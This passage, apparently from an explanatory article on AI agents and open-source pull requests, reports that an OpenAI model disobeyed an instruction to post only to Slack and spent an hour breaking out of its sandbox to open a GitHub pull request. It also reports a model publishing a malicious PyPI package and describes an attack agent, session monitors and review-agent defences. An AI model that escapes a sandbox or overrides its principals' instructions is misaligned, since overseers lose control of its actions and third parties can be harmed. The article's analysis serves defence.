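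An earlier test by Anthropic shows how much the maintainer's decision mattered. According to Gooding, Mythos 5 published a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, where no maintainer had to accept it. The package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI removed it.

### The pull request OpenAI didn't want

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unauthorised pull request that contained useful code. OpenAI was internally testing a model designed to work alone for very long periods on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions and opened a pull request on GitHub.

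To do so, it had to get around a sandbox that blocked outside access. It spent an hour finding a weakness and then opened the pull request. Earlier models had also looked for a way out but had given up.

The result resembles a prompt injection, because the model followed text in its working material over its user's instructions. The contest's organisers didn't intend this, however. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long runs, which could have contributed here, though OpenAI doesn't say that it did.

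OpenAI soon closed the pull request, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cite it. Claude Opus 4.7 produced one of these while the company Prime Intellect was testing it on the same contest. Claude read the OpenAI model's pull request, built on the idea and credited it. Closing a pull request doesn't remove it from view, so an agent could just as easily have picked up a bad idea this way.

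After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It then trained the model to remember instructions better and added a monitor that can pause a session. The monitor follows the whole session, because checking each action separately can miss a series of harmless-looking steps towards something the user has forbidden. OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, though it gives no figures. It judged the ones they missed to be minor.

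### Whether a review agent would have been enough

A maintainer who receives a pull request can't tell whether its author is malicious, overzealous or ignoring an instruction. The difference matters more to whoever runs the agent. hackerbot-claw's operator wanted to break into projects and had no reason to restrain the agent. AISI and OpenAI didn't intend their agents' actions, so they have good reason to limit the agents' internet access and monitor their sessions.

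They can also give clearer instructions. According to SC Media, AISI thinks prompts that define the task's limits and discourage deceiving real people might help. OpenAI's experience is a reason not to rely on this, since its model disobeyed a clear instruction about where to post and got past the sandbox meant to enforce it.

For most of hackerbot-claw's targets, a review agent would have been too late, as BewAIre was at Datadog, because the attacker only needed the workflow to run and didn't need a merge. These projects needed workflows that don't run strangers' code or insert strangers' text into commands, and tokens with too few permissions to be worth stealing.

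The attack on myNetwork did need a merge, so a review agent would have had time to help. Claude helped Demir confirm that the code was malicious, but he already suspected this and had run the code himself. A review agent that read the discussion would have found a confident denial and an apparently independent endorsement. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that such claims can sway a reviewer, but an agent that saw only the code would not have seen them. An agent that also ran the code would have needed an isolated environment like Demir's, because his test briefly gave Mythos 5 control inside the container.

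Neither a review agent nor a person could have recognised that the pull request from OpenAI's model was unauthorised. The change improved the contest's code, and nothing in the code would have revealed that OpenAI had told its model not to post there.
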